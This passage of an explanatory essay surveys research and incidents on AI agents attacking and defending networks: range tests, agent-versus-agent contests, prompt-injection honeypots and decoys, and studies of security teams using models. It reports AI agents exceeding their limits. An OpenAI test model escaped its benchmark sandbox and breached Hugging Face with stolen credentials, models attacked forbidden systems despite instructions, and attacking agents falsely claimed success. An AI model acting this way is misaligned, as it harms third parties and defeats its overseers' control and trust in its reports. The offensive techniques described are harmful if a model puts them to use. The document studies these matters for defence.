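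AISI also made a mistake in setting up the range, which gave the models more access to internal systems than it had intended. The models had no login details, but they started roughly where an attacker with a foothold would. The result is therefore strong evidence that an agent inside a well-configured network can take it over without a password, but much weaker evidence that it could get in from the internet. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version.

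AISI turned off the models' safeguards for the test, so a criminal using the public versions would have a harder time. Criminals could get around the safeguards by using open-weight models, the best of which AISI found were four to seven months behind the closed models. If that gap holds, open-weight models as capable as GPT-6 Astra, which came out in September 2026, would become available between January and April 2027. AISI cautions that its measurements don't predict whether open models will match the largest recent jumps in capability.

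These tests involve almost no human skill, since the agent works alone after receiving a goal. Earlier research studied how much AI helps a human attacker. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* describes a randomised trial that AISI commissioned to measure this for people below expert level. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 participants attempted hacking challenges. Such a trial can separate the model's contribution from the person's, but the person matters less once an agent can complete the attack alone.

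### Attacks with and without passwords

Booz Allen, an American defence contractor, tested 18 American and Chinese models on a realistic company network built on Active Directory (*The Offensive Frontier*, 2026). The test varied the starting access: each model attacked both with and without credentials, meaning a valid username and password or something equivalent. Booz Allen scored the models from the network's logs, so false claims of success didn't raise a model's score.

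In the original round, 17 of the 18 models got into the network. Four took control of the domain, and so of the system that manages everyone's accounts. Another four got as far as moving between machines, and two more as far as obtaining credentials. Booz Allen says only one model could carry out the complete attack. The company later tested newer models and revised the rankings.

Booz Allen's overall index averages one score for how far a model gets through an attack and another for how well it finds flaws in finished programs without their source code. Claude Mythos scored 86 and 74, for an index of 80. The second score measures what an outsider can do without white-box access, and 74 is high for a task that withholds the information a defender would have.

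The attack score doesn't show how much difference the credentials made, because it combines progress made with and without them into one number.

| Test | Where the agent started | Who was defending | Result and cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARTEMIS, better version | Student account | IT staff, who let suspicious actions through | Nine valid findings, $59 an hour |
| ARTEMIS, GPT-5 version | Student account | IT staff, who let suspicious actions through | Six valid findings, $18 an hour |
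| The Last Ones, later Mythos Preview | Access to the network | Nobody | 6 of 10 attempts; a full run with Opus 4.6 costs about $85 |
| Zero Energy, GPT-6.2 Astra | Unintended access to internal systems, no login details | Automated controls only | 12 of 12 runs, median $168 |
| Zero Energy, GPT-6 Astra | Unintended access to internal systems, no login details | Automated controls only | 11 of 11 completed runs, median $429 |
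| Booz Allen, 18 models | Both with and without credentials | Detection software recorded the attacks for scoring | 4 of 18 models took control of the domain |

In most of these tests, the agents started with something a complete outsider doesn't have. But none needed the defender's logs, inventory or source code, so the tests support one part of the thesis, that attackers can do without inside data.

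### What changes when somebody is watching

Most stages of Booz Allen's test consist of gaining access. The agent gets into one machine, finds credentials, raises its privileges and moves to other machines until it controls the domain. So attackers' agents eventually need privileged access too. Unlike a defender's agent, they have to acquire it during the attack, and someone could notice them at each step.

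Suppose an attack has 32 steps, like The Last Ones, and each step independently has a 2% chance of causing an alert that someone acts on. The defender then catches the attacker about 48% of the time. If the chance per step rises to 5%, the defender catches the attacker about 81% of the time. Small improvements in detection add up over a long attack, and an agent that can compare logs with account records is meant to make such improvements. But one well-placed false explanation could make the agent dismiss an alert that covers several steps, so the attacker doesn't have to fool it at every step.

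Current models seem to be much better at breaking in than at staying hidden. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* scored these skills separately.

| Skill | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Attacking a simulated network | 94% | 100% |
| Finding and exploiting flaws | 85% | 100% |
| Evading detection | 51% | 52% |

GPT-6 Astra solved a range that GPT-5.6 Sol couldn't, but it was no better at evasion. A test without defenders therefore measures the skills that have improved most but not evasion, which has barely changed. Irregular also found that GPT-6 Astra couldn't successfully attack fully hardened targets. That is hard to reconcile with its record on Zero Energy, unless Irregular's targets were better protected or the accidental foothold made a large difference.

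AISI says it will build ranges with active monitoring and real-time response. These should give a better idea of how often an agent's attack on a defended company would succeed. To test whether access puts defenders at a disadvantage, researchers would also have to keep the attacker the same and vary what the defender's agent can see. An agent that succeeds without inside data shows that attackers can do without it, but not that having it hurts defenders. In the ARTEMIS experiment, more information made the search for flaws easier.

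### Attacks outside the laboratory

In July 2026 an AI agent broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026), the intruder uploaded a malicious dataset, exploited flaws in the software that processes datasets, and then gained wider permissions. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the intruder reached some internal datasets and several credentials that the company's services used. The company found no sign of tampering with its public models.

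The intruder was a model that OpenAI was testing. Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026) describes how the model broke out of its sandbox during a cybersecurity benchmark and exploited a previously unknown flaw. It then used stolen credentials to run programs on Hugging Face's live systems. No human directed the attack. ThreatCluster's *AI-Driven Intrusion at Hugging Face* (2026) counts about 17,600 actions over four and a half days, or nearly three a minute.

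At least one of the flaws was new, but they were of familiar kinds. Hugging Face's software had to open files written by outsiders, which is also what made Symantec's virus scanner dangerous. Once inside, the agent could reuse credentials and move from one internal system to another. It didn't need Hugging Face to give it inside information, because it collected what it needed along the way.

Taking so many actions also made the intruder easier to catch. If each action independently had a 1 in 10,000 chance of triggering an alert, 17,600 actions would have about an 83% chance of triggering at least one, though an agent that repeats a harmless-looking action may never trigger any. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and says it relied largely on its own AI to do so and to work out what had happened.

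Reconstructing an attack requires reading records that contain the attacker's text, so the defender in this real attack benefited from giving AI the disputed access. The benefit was only partial, because the intruder had already reached internal data and credentials.

The incident also suggests that some operators of attacking agents have more to lose than a rented machine. OpenAI was running a test, and its model attacked another company without anyone asking it to. Companies that use offensive agents for legitimate purposes have reputations and legal duties, so they have to contain those agents much as defenders do.

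Other attacks have had human instigators. According to Booz Allen, Anthropic reported an espionage campaign in the autumn of 2025 in which AI did almost all the work. Booz Allen also mentions reports that, by mid-August 2026, suspected Chinese actors had used autonomous agents against several government organisations in one Asian country.

Happe and colleagues identify the ransomware operation mentioned earlier as JadePuffer and describe it as the first documented case of its kind. They also report that someone used freely available software to run an agent that hacked Thailand's Ministry of Finance. An attacker therefore doesn't need to build an agent system from scratch, just as the ARTEMIS researchers didn't need to train a model.

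These cases show that autonomous attacks happen, but not how often they succeed, because the public hears mainly about intrusions that somebody noticed and chose to disclose. Happe and colleagues also looked at AI companies' reports on misuse of their models. Most attackers in those reports used AI to speed up familiar work such as gathering information, writing malware and composing phishing messages, and they rarely used it for new kinds of attack. That fits the university test, where old software and weak passwords were enough. A company can therefore take away much of what these attackers need by installing updates and controlling access properly, whether or not it uses AI.

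### When the attacking agent works for the defender

Defenders can use the same agents to find flaws before attackers do. Over two weeks, AISI used several advanced models to look for configuration mistakes in its research platform, and found and fixed several problems. It ran the search on a staging version, a copy used to test changes before they reach the live system. A staging version gives an agent a detailed view of the system while keeping the agent's mistakes from affecting people who depend on the live one.

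However, many penetration tests have to take place on live systems, where an agent that succeeds will see whatever an intruder would have seen. Happe and Cito point out that if the model runs in an AI company's cloud, the client's sensitive data goes there too, along with details of any flaw the agent finds. Such an agent can combine all three parts of Willison's "lethal trifecta" with powerful tools. Happe and Cito therefore consider offensive agents valuable targets, since someone who hijacked one could turn it on its owner or a third party.

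Instructions alone don't reliably keep such an agent within bounds. In earlier experiments that Happe and Cito cite, researchers told models to attack only the machines in a laboratory network, but some attacked forbidden systems anyway. A criminal might not care, but a hired tester has to prevent this. The network that a tester's agent runs on therefore needs to limit which machines the agent can reach, for the same reason that a defender's agent needs limits on what it can change.

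## Direct contests, and traps set for attackers' agents

Penetration tests without a defender measure only the attacker's performance. Some researchers have therefore set AI agents against each other on the same machines, giving the defender the administrator's password and the attacker only an address. Others have planted false material for attacking agents to read. Both kinds of experiment test the claim that attackers' agents have no weakness equivalent to the defenders'.

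### Fifteen-minute matches

In *Cybersecurity AI*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025) ran 23 matches on Hack The Box, a training site for hackers. In each match, two teams had identical Linux machines that contained flaws. Each team ran two agents at once, one to defend its own machine and one to attack the opponent's. All the agents used Claude Sonnet 4. The defending agent could log in to its machine as root, the account that controls everything, while the attacking agent had only the other machine's network address. Teams scored points for capturing files that proved they had broken in and for keeping their own services running.

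The 23 matches produced 46 attacks and 46 defences. The researchers counted an attack as successful if the agent got into the opponent's machine at all, and they tried three definitions of a successful defence.

| Definition of success | Number out of 46 | Rate | Compared with the attackers' rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker gets into the machine | 13 | 28.3% | |
| Defender patches at least one flaw | 25 | 54.3% | Higher (p = 0.019) |
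| Defender patches a flaw and all services stay up | 11 | 23.9% | No significant difference (p = 0.81) |
| Same, and nobody gets in | 7 | 15.2% | No significant difference (p = 0.21) |

The p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large if the true rates were equal. Researchers usually call a result significant when its p-value is below 0.05.

The defenders' lead disappeared mainly because 14 of the 25 teams that patched something didn't keep their services fully available. The defending agents often changed settings that had nothing to do with the flaw, such as those for remote login. A company would object to interruptions too, so it's reasonable to count availability. However, the defenders may not have caused every interruption. In one match both teams lost most of their availability points, although neither had patched anything or broken in.

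The definitions also became stricter only for the defenders. The attack rate would be 13.0% if an attacker had to capture the first proof file, and 2.2% if it had to take full control of the machine. The strictest definition of defence also excludes any machine whose defender patched nothing, even if it stayed up and nobody got in. In the match results, 18 machines (39%) kept full service without a break-in, and the defender had patched nothing on 11 of them. The owners of those 11 would have been satisfied with the result, though the defending agent may deserve no credit for it.

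Patching wasn't a good measure of protection either. Attackers got into 8 of the 25 machines where the defender had patched something, and 5 of the other 21. Some of those patches may have come after the break-in or fixed the wrong flaw.

Balassone and colleagues conclude that an offensive advantage isn't inevitable, and describe the two sides as near parity. The first conclusion is modest and has some support, since most attacks in the matches failed. The evidence for parity is weak. Under the strictest definition, the 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from attackers being about 30 percentage points ahead to defenders being about 4 points ahead, and a sample this small could easily miss a large advantage.

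The format also differed from real attacks in ways that helped both sides. The fifteen-minute limit helped the defenders because it is too short for many attacks with several stages. The defenders also didn't need approval to install a fix, so the matches leave out the slow patching that worries people who expect attackers to win. But they had to start work on an unfamiliar machine at the same moment as the attackers, whereas a company can prepare for months. People sometimes had to redirect the agents, and all the agents used the same 2025 model. The lead researchers work for Alias Robotics, which develops the agent software that the study urges defenders to adopt.

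### Contests on whole networks

Alias Robotics took part in a larger set of contests the following year. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) used Claude Opus 4.6 to attack simulated networks, first with no defender and then with AI defenders in different positions.

A defending agent with broad access did much better than one with narrow access. On a network of six machines, the attacker captured all six target files when nobody was defending, four when a single agent defended one server, and none when one agent had root access to every machine. On a network of 30 machines, the attacker captured 20 of 30 files without a defender, between 18 and 21 when one machine had a defender, and none when one agent controlled all the machines. The model for that last agent cost $1.31 to run.

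But the defenders achieved the last result by setting the firewalls to block all traffic, which made every server unreachable. This would have counted as a failure in the earlier matches, where services had to stay up. The experiment shows that a defender with enough access can shut an attacker out, but not that it can do so while the company keeps working.

The researchers then ran longer contests on two more realistic networks, built by a company that trains military and government teams. The defender had full documentation, administrators' passwords, access to the monitoring systems and a 30-minute head start. On the first network, an unopposed attacker had taken over 11 of 13 machines in about four hours. Against the Opus 4.6 defender, it needed 12 hours to take over six, but those six still gave it control of the whole domain.

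The defender had changed the passwords of all the domain accounts, but not the factory-set password on the monitoring system. The attacker logged in to that system with the factory password and read the new passwords in its record of the defender's commands. A defender with less power couldn't have left such a record. This is an example of the access argument in practice, although nobody misled the defender's agent, and a competent engineer would have changed the factory password.

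On the second network, the defender blocked the attacker within 48 minutes, and the attacker took over no machines in almost seven hours. Without a defender, the attacker had taken over 16 machines, but over five sessions totalling about 48 hours. The defender explains only part of the difference. A smaller model also kept the attacker out of this network for more than four hours, even though it had put its firewall rules on the wrong machine. Strong passwords and other existing protections were the main obstacle to the attacker. On the first network, the same small model locked itself out of its own machine, and the attacker did as well as it had with no opponent. The researchers ran each of these pairings only once.

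Neither study measured how easily an attacker could take over the defender's agent. In early trials for the 2026 contests, attacking agents that were blocked sometimes attacked the defender's machine, and the researchers told them not to. The researchers also kept the two agents on separate machines so that neither could read the other's instructions. These rules were sensible for a fair contest, but they excluded attempts to take over the defender's agent, which matter a great deal to the dispute about access.

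### Traps for attacking agents

A honeypot is a fake system set up to attract intruders. Legitimate users have no reason to touch it, so any visitor is suspicious. Honeypots have another use against attackers' LLM agents, which read whatever the fake system sends back and may act on it.

*Hacking Back the AI-Hacker* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024) describes Mantis, an early system of this kind. Mantis used prompt injection against the attacking agent, either to trap it in endless, pointless work or to make it give the defender control of the attacker's machine. The researchers tested three attacking agents, mainly with GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on three very easy targets, chosen because an agent that can break in quickly has less time to fall into a trap. Mantis cut the agents' success rate from between 60% and 100%, depending on the agent and target, to under 3%, and the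 defender achieved its aim about 95% of the time.

Fixed traps like these no longer seem to work on strong models. In *AgentSnare*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) placed 13 of them, including Mantis-type traps, in 15 web applications and had four newer models each attack every application three times. The models broke in for 29 of the 60 model-application pairs, the same number as without traps. They ignored traps unrelated to their goals and gave up on others after one or two checks.

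AgentSnare, the researchers' own system, adds new decoys as the attacker explores and keeps them consistent with what the attacker has already seen. None of the 60 combinations led to a break-in. The decoys took up about half of the attackers' actions. Agents claimed to have finished the job 724 times, and in 648 of those cases their evidence came from a decoy.

As in Canale's triage experiment, believable evidence misled recent models, but planted commands mostly failed. Training a model to ignore commands in its data protects both attackers' and defenders' agents, but neither side's agent can do its job while ignoring the evidence.

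*A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (Roh, Ryu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses decoys to recognise attackers, then sends all their later requests to an isolated copy of the application. The researchers tested it against Claude Opus 4.8 and against ARTEX, an attack program that criminals and spies were using by late August 2026.

| Defence | Attacker | Break-ins without the defence | Break-ins with it |
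|---|---|---|---|
| Mantis | Three agents, mainly GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 60–100% of runs | Under 3% |
| 13 fixed traps together | Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, MiniMax M3, GLM-5.3 | 29 of 60 | 29 of 60 |
| AgentSnare | The same four models | 29 of 60 | 0 of 60 |
| Diversion to a copy | Claude Opus 4.8 | 26 of 40 | 5 of 40 |
| Diversion to a copy | ARTEX with DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 20 of 40 | 0 of 40 (31 valid runs) |
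| Diversion to a copy, new applications | ARTEX with DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 15 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

In about half of the ARTEX runs with diversion, the attack worked on the copy rather than the original. The defender didn't need to know about the flaw in advance, which makes diversion useful against flaws that nobody has fixed yet.

These defences may still be beatable, despite the zeros in the table. Wang and colleagues limited each attacker to 200 actions per attempt and left the real application within reach, so an agent allowed more actions might have found its way back to it. Two of their four models also made only 5 of the 29 break-ins that occurred without a defence. Roh and colleagues didn't compare diverting an attacker with blocking it once the system has recognised it, so it's unclear how much the copy adds. Other traps have done less well. AgentTrap, which Roh and colleagues cite,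 reduced attackers' success only from 95.8% to 79.2%.

### When fixing the flaw is enough

Ghifiardi (2026), in *Optional Traps*, compared a trap with ordinary security work. The test server leaked a password that gave access to protected records, and a small open model stole the records in all 20 runs. It stole them in none of the runs when Ghifiardi either closed the leak or replaced the leaked password with a fake one that raised an alarm. The trap prevented no more thefts than the simple fix, but it let the defender detect the attacker and cut it off in 19 of the 20 runs.

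In an earlier trial, Ghifiardi left the real leak open and placed decoys elsewhere on the server. The agent took the real password and never looked at the decoys. These experiments used small models and one artificial server. The defender also knew about the flaw, but traps are more useful when the defender doesn't know where the flaw is.

Ghifiardi also found that traps can catch legitimate agents. In one trial, an agent that already had the correct password picked up the fake one, used it and lost its access. Honeypots rely on legitimate users leaving them alone, but a company's own AI agents may use them. A company that runs both agents and traps should make its automatic responses easy to reverse, as Ghifiardi's 15-minute suspension was.

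### Where the defender's access helped

The defenders in these experiments used their access to build better traps. In Roh and colleagues' system, a model predicted where an attacker would look by reading the application's source code and configuration, which an outsider couldn't have done so easily.

The model read the source code and did all its work before the attack, so it never saw anything the attacker wrote. During the attack, fixed rules decided who was an attacker. The job as a whole needed both confidential data and hostile text, but no single agent needed both. This is evidence against the necessity claim for at least one defensive job.

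The researchers also tried a version in which a model read the attacker's traffic and added new decoys to the copy. Opus 4.8 then broke into one of 40 applications instead of five, but a difference that small could be chance. This version also had stricter rules for recognising attackers, which could explain any improvement. So there is no clear evidence that exposing a model to the attacker's text improved this defence.

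### What each side loses

Wasted computing is the least expensive loss for an attacker. The penetration tests described earlier cost tens or hundreds of dollars each, so even a trap that doubles that cost won't deter an attacker with a valuable target.

A false report can do the attacker more harm. In the runs with diversion, ARTEX reported a planted secret as genuine on 30 of 120 tasks, and on 20 of those it had no working attack. An operator with hundreds of targets would have to check such reports, much as the maintainers of cURL have to check reports of flaws. If the planted secret is a password, trying it may alert the defender. Better models may avoid reporting planted secrets, since Opus 4.8 never submitted one in 80 runs.

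Attackers can also give away information about themselves. Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026), in *Say Shibboleth*, built fake services that identify the model behind an attack, without prompt injection, from what it writes while trying to get in. The services picked the right model out of 15 about 90% of the time and, in a separate test, the right agent software out of four 92% of the time. Models told to give a false name still left useful clues in their writing. Knowing the model doesn't reveal who is using it, but it could help investigators link attacks, and perhaps help the model's developer find the account used.

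The worst outcome for an attacker is that the defender takes control of the attacking machine, as Mantis did in 2024. Its developers accept that legal and ethical concerns limit hacking back, so most companies can't rely on it. Those concerns don't stop criminals from misleading a defender's agent.

A defender can lose far more than an attacker, as the Ghostjacking demonstration showed. In the earlier invented example, a hijacked agent with moderate access cost its company $1 million, while the operator of a misled attacking agent might lose $200 of computing and a rented server. If "equivalent" in the one-sidedness claim means equally large losses, the claim is mostly right about outsiders who attack from disposable machines.

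A trap's value to a defender is the damage it prevents, not the attacker's loss. When a trap diverts an attack that would have succeeded, the attacker may lose only $200, but the company keeps its customer records. The damage prevented can be as large as the damage from one of the defender's own agents being hijacked.

Defenders also have more opportunities to mislead the other side's agents, because they control nearly everything an attacking agent reads about its target, while an outside attacker can usually write to only a few log fields.

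### How attackers can respond

Running the agent on a disposable machine protects the operator from being hacked back, and may make the operator harder to trace. It doesn't help the agent tell a real application from a copy, so it does little against diversion.

Retrying helps more, especially for an attacker who doesn't care which company it breaks into. Without diversion, Opus 4.8 broke into 26 of 40 applications, or one for every 1.5 attempts. With diversion, it broke into one for every eight attempts. If each attempt costs the same, diversion makes a break-in about five times as expensive. That could deter an attacker who makes a small profit on each target, but not one who expects to steal millions.

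An attacker who wants one particular company can't move on to an easier target, and repeated attempts may keep failing for the same reason, but the attacker can come back under another identity. Roh and colleagues' system could always identify the attacker's requests because the test gave the attacker a separate connection. On the real internet, an attacker who changed address would start again as an unknown visitor. Roh and colleagues didn't test this, and they call the system's ability to identify the attacker the most exposed assumption in their design.

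Attackers can also make their agents more suspicious. Pasquini and colleagues cite an agent called Rouxii, which identified known honeypots 97% of the time when its instructions listed specific clues and 19% of the time when they didn't. But when Wang and colleagues tested Rouxii on 15 applications, it broke into three with no defence and none with AgentSnare. Of its claims of success against AgentSnare, 78% relied on decoy evidence, a smaller share than for an ordinary agent using the same model. Roh and colleagues also told their attackers to distrust convenient shortcuts, but the diversion still worked.

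These responses work best for an outsider who has nothing to lose yet. An intruder already inside on a stolen account risks more with each mistake, just as with failed injections, and a spy who wants to stay for months has the most to lose from traps. The difference between the attacker's and defender's losses is therefore largest at a company's public web server and shrinks as the attacker moves further into the network.

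## What studies of working security teams have found

The researchers in those contests gave the defending agents administrators' passwords. Working security teams have mostly given their models much less access. Researchers have watched a few of these teams at work and interviewed people from others, and their findings give some idea of how useful a model is at different levels of access.

### A chatbot that can't see the company's systems

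eSentire, a company that watches other organisations' networks for intruders, let its analysts use GPT-4 through a web page from May 2023. Singh, Tariq and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs in the SOC*, studied the 3,090 usable queries that 45 analysts sent over ten months. The model had no connection to the internet or to eSentire's internal systems, and the rules barred analysts from giving it confidential data. It therefore knew only what an analyst typed.

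Analysts wanted help with commands in 31% of queries, most often asking what a command did. Another 22% asked the model to write or improve text such as an incident description, and 11% concerned code, scripts or search patterns. Digitalisation World's *Enhancing cybersecurity with ChatGPT-4* reports that only 4% of requests sought a direct answer. CSIRO, the Australian science agency behind the research, says in its *AI cybersecurity study* that analysts preferred evidence and context for making their own decisions.

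It is hard to tell how much of that preference comes from the restrictions. An analyst who can't show the model a customer's confidential records has little reason to ask it whether someone has broken into the customer's network.

Use grew from fewer than 10 queries a day in the summer of 2023 to over 30 in early 2024. The 45 analysts had all volunteered, and 34 of them used the model only lightly, while one sent about 600 of the queries. The growth suggests that some analysts found the model worth using. But Singh and colleagues analysed the questions, not the quality of the answers, so the study doesn't show how often the model was right or how much time it saved.

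Some of the commands analysts pasted in presumably came from attackers, so even this model read hostile text. An attacker might have misled it about what a command did. But the model could not change anything, and it had no company records to leak beyond what the analyst had typed.

### An assistant that can read records but not change them

In *It is Not Yet Another Tool*, Banstola, Irving and colleagues (2026) gave a model much more to read. Two doctoral students worked as analysts in a large university's security operations center (SOC), and the team built a triage agent based on what they learned there. The fieldwork lasted about 14 months, and other analysts could use the agent during the last four. The researchers examined 108 tickets (records of alerts awaiting a decision) that six of these analysts worked on with the agent between late April and the end of July 2026.

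For a typical ticket, the agent checks the reputation of an outside address, searches the logs for the university machine that contacted it, and looks up who owns that machine. It then drafts a report. Analysts had been doing this by copying values from one system into the next. The agent can call only a fixed set of functions that retrieve information, so it can't close a ticket or disable an account. The model runs on a computer inside the SOC, so internal addresses and people's names aren't sent to AI companies.

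These limits would prevent the worst result of the Ghostjacking demonstration, in which a misled agent redirected a company's web and email traffic. A bad run could still do more than waste an investigation, which Banstola and colleagues say is the only harm. The agent could give a wrong verdict that an analyst accepts. It could also leak confidential records, because it reads them alongside text that outsiders can influence, and it can search the web and query outside services. Willison calls this combination the "lethal trifecta", although the agent's fixed functions limit what it could send out.

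Analysts used at least part of the agent's text in 98 of the 108 final reports, but they kept its recommended action on 74 tickets and its verdict on 72.

| Agent's verdict | Tickets | Analyst agreed | Analyst disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 38 | 38 | 0 |
| Uncertain | 40 | 12 | 26 harmless, 2 malicious |
| Malicious | 30 | 22 | 7 harmless, 1 uncertain |

Analysts accepted the agent's verdict all 38 times it judged a ticket harmless, which is the verdict an intruder would want. The agent may have been right every time, but the analysts had seen its report before they decided, and nobody independently rechecked the tickets, so the agreement can't show how accurate it was. The researchers had offered the agent only to analysts whom the SOC's managers considered more experienced, so that they would be less likely to miss its mistakes.

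In the first four weeks, analysts ran only 1.4% of the SOC's tickets through the agent, and one insisted on repeating its lookups by hand. The researchers then made it attach screenshots of the pages it had consulted, and later improved the layout of its reports. By the last four weeks, analysts were using the agent on about 48% of tickets.

The screenshots come from the software that performs the lookups, so the language model can't invent them. The model did once make up a suspicious web address, which the analyst discovered by asking where it came from. Screenshots don't help against planted evidence, though, because a real screenshot of a log entry still shows whatever the attacker wrote there.

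### How much time the assistants save

Banstola and colleagues estimate that the agent saved its three main users 30% to 50% of their time per ticket. One analyst closed tickets in a median of 9.9 minutes with the agent and had estimated 10 to 20 minutes without it. Another took 7.6 minutes, compared with an estimate of about 15. The third took 20.6 minutes but had estimated 8 minutes for a routine ticket and 20 to 30 for a complex one, so that analyst's records don't clearly show a saving.

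All the figures for manual work are the analysts' guesses. The analysts also chose which tickets to give the agent and may have picked ones it handled well. But the recorded times include interruptions, which makes the agent look slower than it was.

A randomised trial avoids some of these problems. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, assigned 148 people with varied experience of security work to investigate simulated alerts with or without AI. It concluded that AI tools "materially improve quality, speed, and accuracy", according to IT Brief Australia. Dropzone AI, which sells AI for this work, supported the project but reportedly had no influence on the findings. The trial is better evidence that AI causes the improvement than the university's before-and-after estimates are, but weaker evidence of how much AI helps on a normal working day, when analysts have other alerts waiting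 and untidy records to search.

Much larger savings appear in unverified accounts. Nath, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Like a Hammer, It Can Build, It Can Break*, analysed 892 relevant posts from security forums on Reddit, written between December 2022 and September 2025. One senior analyst wrote that an LLM had cut the average time to triage an alert from about 45 minutes to under two. Others complained that checking the model's output added work.

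### Knowledge that isn't in any database

The university's agent was often unsure about alerts that analysts found easy. Of the 26 tickets that the agent was unsure about and analysts closed as harmless, 15 involved the same alert, about a service that can make a private machine reachable from the internet. In a company, this alert might mean that an intruder had opened a way in. University students, however, often run such services on their own devices. The analysts knew this from experience, but it was not recorded in any system that the agent could query.

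Wider permissions wouldn't have helped with those 15 tickets. They might have helped with some of the 12 where the agent's lookups found nothing and analysts had to fill in details about the device, its user or the traffic.

Analysts could pass on some of their knowledge by rewriting the agent's standing instructions. On the 55 tickets where they used their own version, the final report had a median similarity of 98.2% to the agent's draft, compared with 69.8% on the 38 tickets that used the original instructions. Part of the difference is probably in layout, which the instructions also set. Analysts who write their own instructions may also like the agent more.

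Written knowledge of this kind is also valuable to attackers. Banstola and colleagues won't publish the agent's code or instructions because together they reveal which alerts the SOC investigates, what evidence it considers sufficient and where its coverage ends. They call this "a map of the organization's potential security blind spots". Someone who tricked the agent into revealing its instructions would learn a good deal about how to avoid detection. Explaining to an agent how a company works can therefore make the agent a more valuable target, even if the company grants it no new permissions.

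### Why practitioners judged incident analysis not yet feasible

Thurner, Jost and colleagues interviewed 25 SOC practitioners from 17 organisations between January 2025 and April 2026 for *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026). Missing local knowledge was also a common complaint among these practitioners. The researchers asked each person to list possible uses of LLMs and place them on a grid by likely impact and feasibility. Writing incident reports scored well on both. Participants thought that analysing the incidents themselves would have a high impact but wasn't yet feasible.

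One SOC manager described a model that kept flagging the company's nightly backups. Large encrypted transfers at night look like data theft to anyone who doesn't know the backup schedule. An analyst who had tried an LLM for triage found it too generic for customers' systems. Others said that models lacked information about the company's business priorities as well as technical facts. Judging which alerts are urgent requires knowing which servers the company can't do without.

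Many participants blamed their own organisations more than the models. One engineer spoke of "the inability of the SOC to feed the LLM with the correct data". Companies often own security products that don't work well together, and some have never finished installing them. Connecting a model to these products takes engineering work, whatever permissions the company grants.

The backup alarms, like the students' internet services, led a model to suspect something harmless. Practitioners worried more about the opposite error, missing a real intrusion. They rated over-reliance as the most serious of five risks the researchers put to them, because an analyst who has stopped checking could let an intrusion through. One security chief said, "We went from chasing ghosts to missed attacks." A few practitioners admitted that they didn't always check a model's output.

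These are opinions, and Thurner and colleagues point out that security experts may misjudge why a language model fails. The interviews took place over 15 months of rapid progress and focused mainly on general-purpose chatbots, so some of the pessimism may be out of date. The complaints about missing records and unwritten knowledge should stay relevant for longer, because even a better model can't look up a backup schedule that nobody has given it.

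### Fear of leaks, and what teams do about it

SOC logs can contain patient records and financial transactions, so the practitioners thought a leak would do great damage. All but one distrusted LLM providers. Almost all agreed that running the model on the organisation's own machines would largely solve the problem. Yet 19 of the 25 said they used commercial cloud models in their SOCs, and only seven used self-hosted models.

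A ban on sharing company data with AI models doesn't necessarily stop employees from doing it. A security chief told Thurner and colleagues that employees forwarded company data to their private email accounts so they could paste it into ChatGPT. An official assistant with limited access might be safer, because the company could at least record what the assistant reads.

Hosting a model locally keeps data from the provider but doesn't prevent prompt injection, in which hostile text in the logs manipulates the model. Thurner and colleagues had left prompt injection off their list of risks, but many participants brought it up. Participants who test their own organisations' security by attacking them were especially worried about models with powerful permissions. One had found that a badly configured Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, gave access to every employee's salary.

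The Reddit posts show a similar mix of enthusiasm and worry. Nath and colleagues counted 174 posts positive about what LLM tools can do and 97 negative. On security and privacy, 46 posts were negative and six positive, and on letting the tools work independently, 41 were negative and six positive. These counts can't be used to estimate how common such views are among companies, because the researchers couldn't verify who the posters were and Reddit users tend to be keener on new technology than their coworkers.

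Banstola and colleagues cite another set of interviews, with 28 professionals from 26 organisations, that also found substantial use of LLMs alongside concern about leaks. These studies show that fear of leaks is common among people who use LLMs for security, but not how many organisations have refused to connect a model to their records because of it.

### What agents can do once they have the data

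Two benchmarks published in 2026 avoid the problem of missing records by supplying much of the evidence. Amazon Web Services (AWS), which sells cloud computing, built one of them, *SIR-Bench* (Begimher, Leo and colleagues, 2026), and tested its own agent on it. AWS took 129 patterns from past security investigations and replayed variations of them in test cloud accounts, producing 794 cases. The agent could search the accounts' activity logs and settings. It recognised 97.1% of the 475 real attacks and dismissed 73.4% of the 319 harmless alerts.

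AWS puts experienced human analysts at 85–90% and 70–80% on the same two measures. It took those ranges from general operational data and didn't test analysts on the same cases as the agent, so the agent's apparent lead in spotting attacks is uncertain.

The results also varied with what the logs covered. The logs recorded actions taken in the cloud account but not what programs did inside a machine.

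| Kind of case | Attacks recognised | Harmless alerts dismissed | Share of expected new facts found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to the account | 97.3% | 76.8% | 41.9% |
| Malicious file running on a machine | 96.3% | 47.8% | 18.0% |

The last column counts facts that security engineers expected a good investigation to uncover beyond the alert itself. Begimher and colleagues attribute the poor results on malicious files to the missing logs, which would limit any agent, however capable. The two kinds of case may also differ in difficulty for other reasons. The exact percentages need some caution because the paper puts the overall share of new facts found at 41.9%, but its figures for the four kinds of case average about 34%.

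When evidence was missing, AWS's agent still flagged nearly all the attacks but raised many more false alarms. But in Canale's simulation, the model missed more attacks when it lacked company records. Missing information can evidently cause either error, depending on how an agent treats doubtful cases.

The other benchmark is much harder. In *Before You Hand Over the Wheel*, Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models files from 25 security incidents, such as recordings of network traffic and copies of a computer's memory, along with 229 questions about what had happened. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best. On average, it answered about 82% of an incident's questions correctly, but it got every question right in only eight incidents. GPT-5 averaged about 81% and fully solved five.

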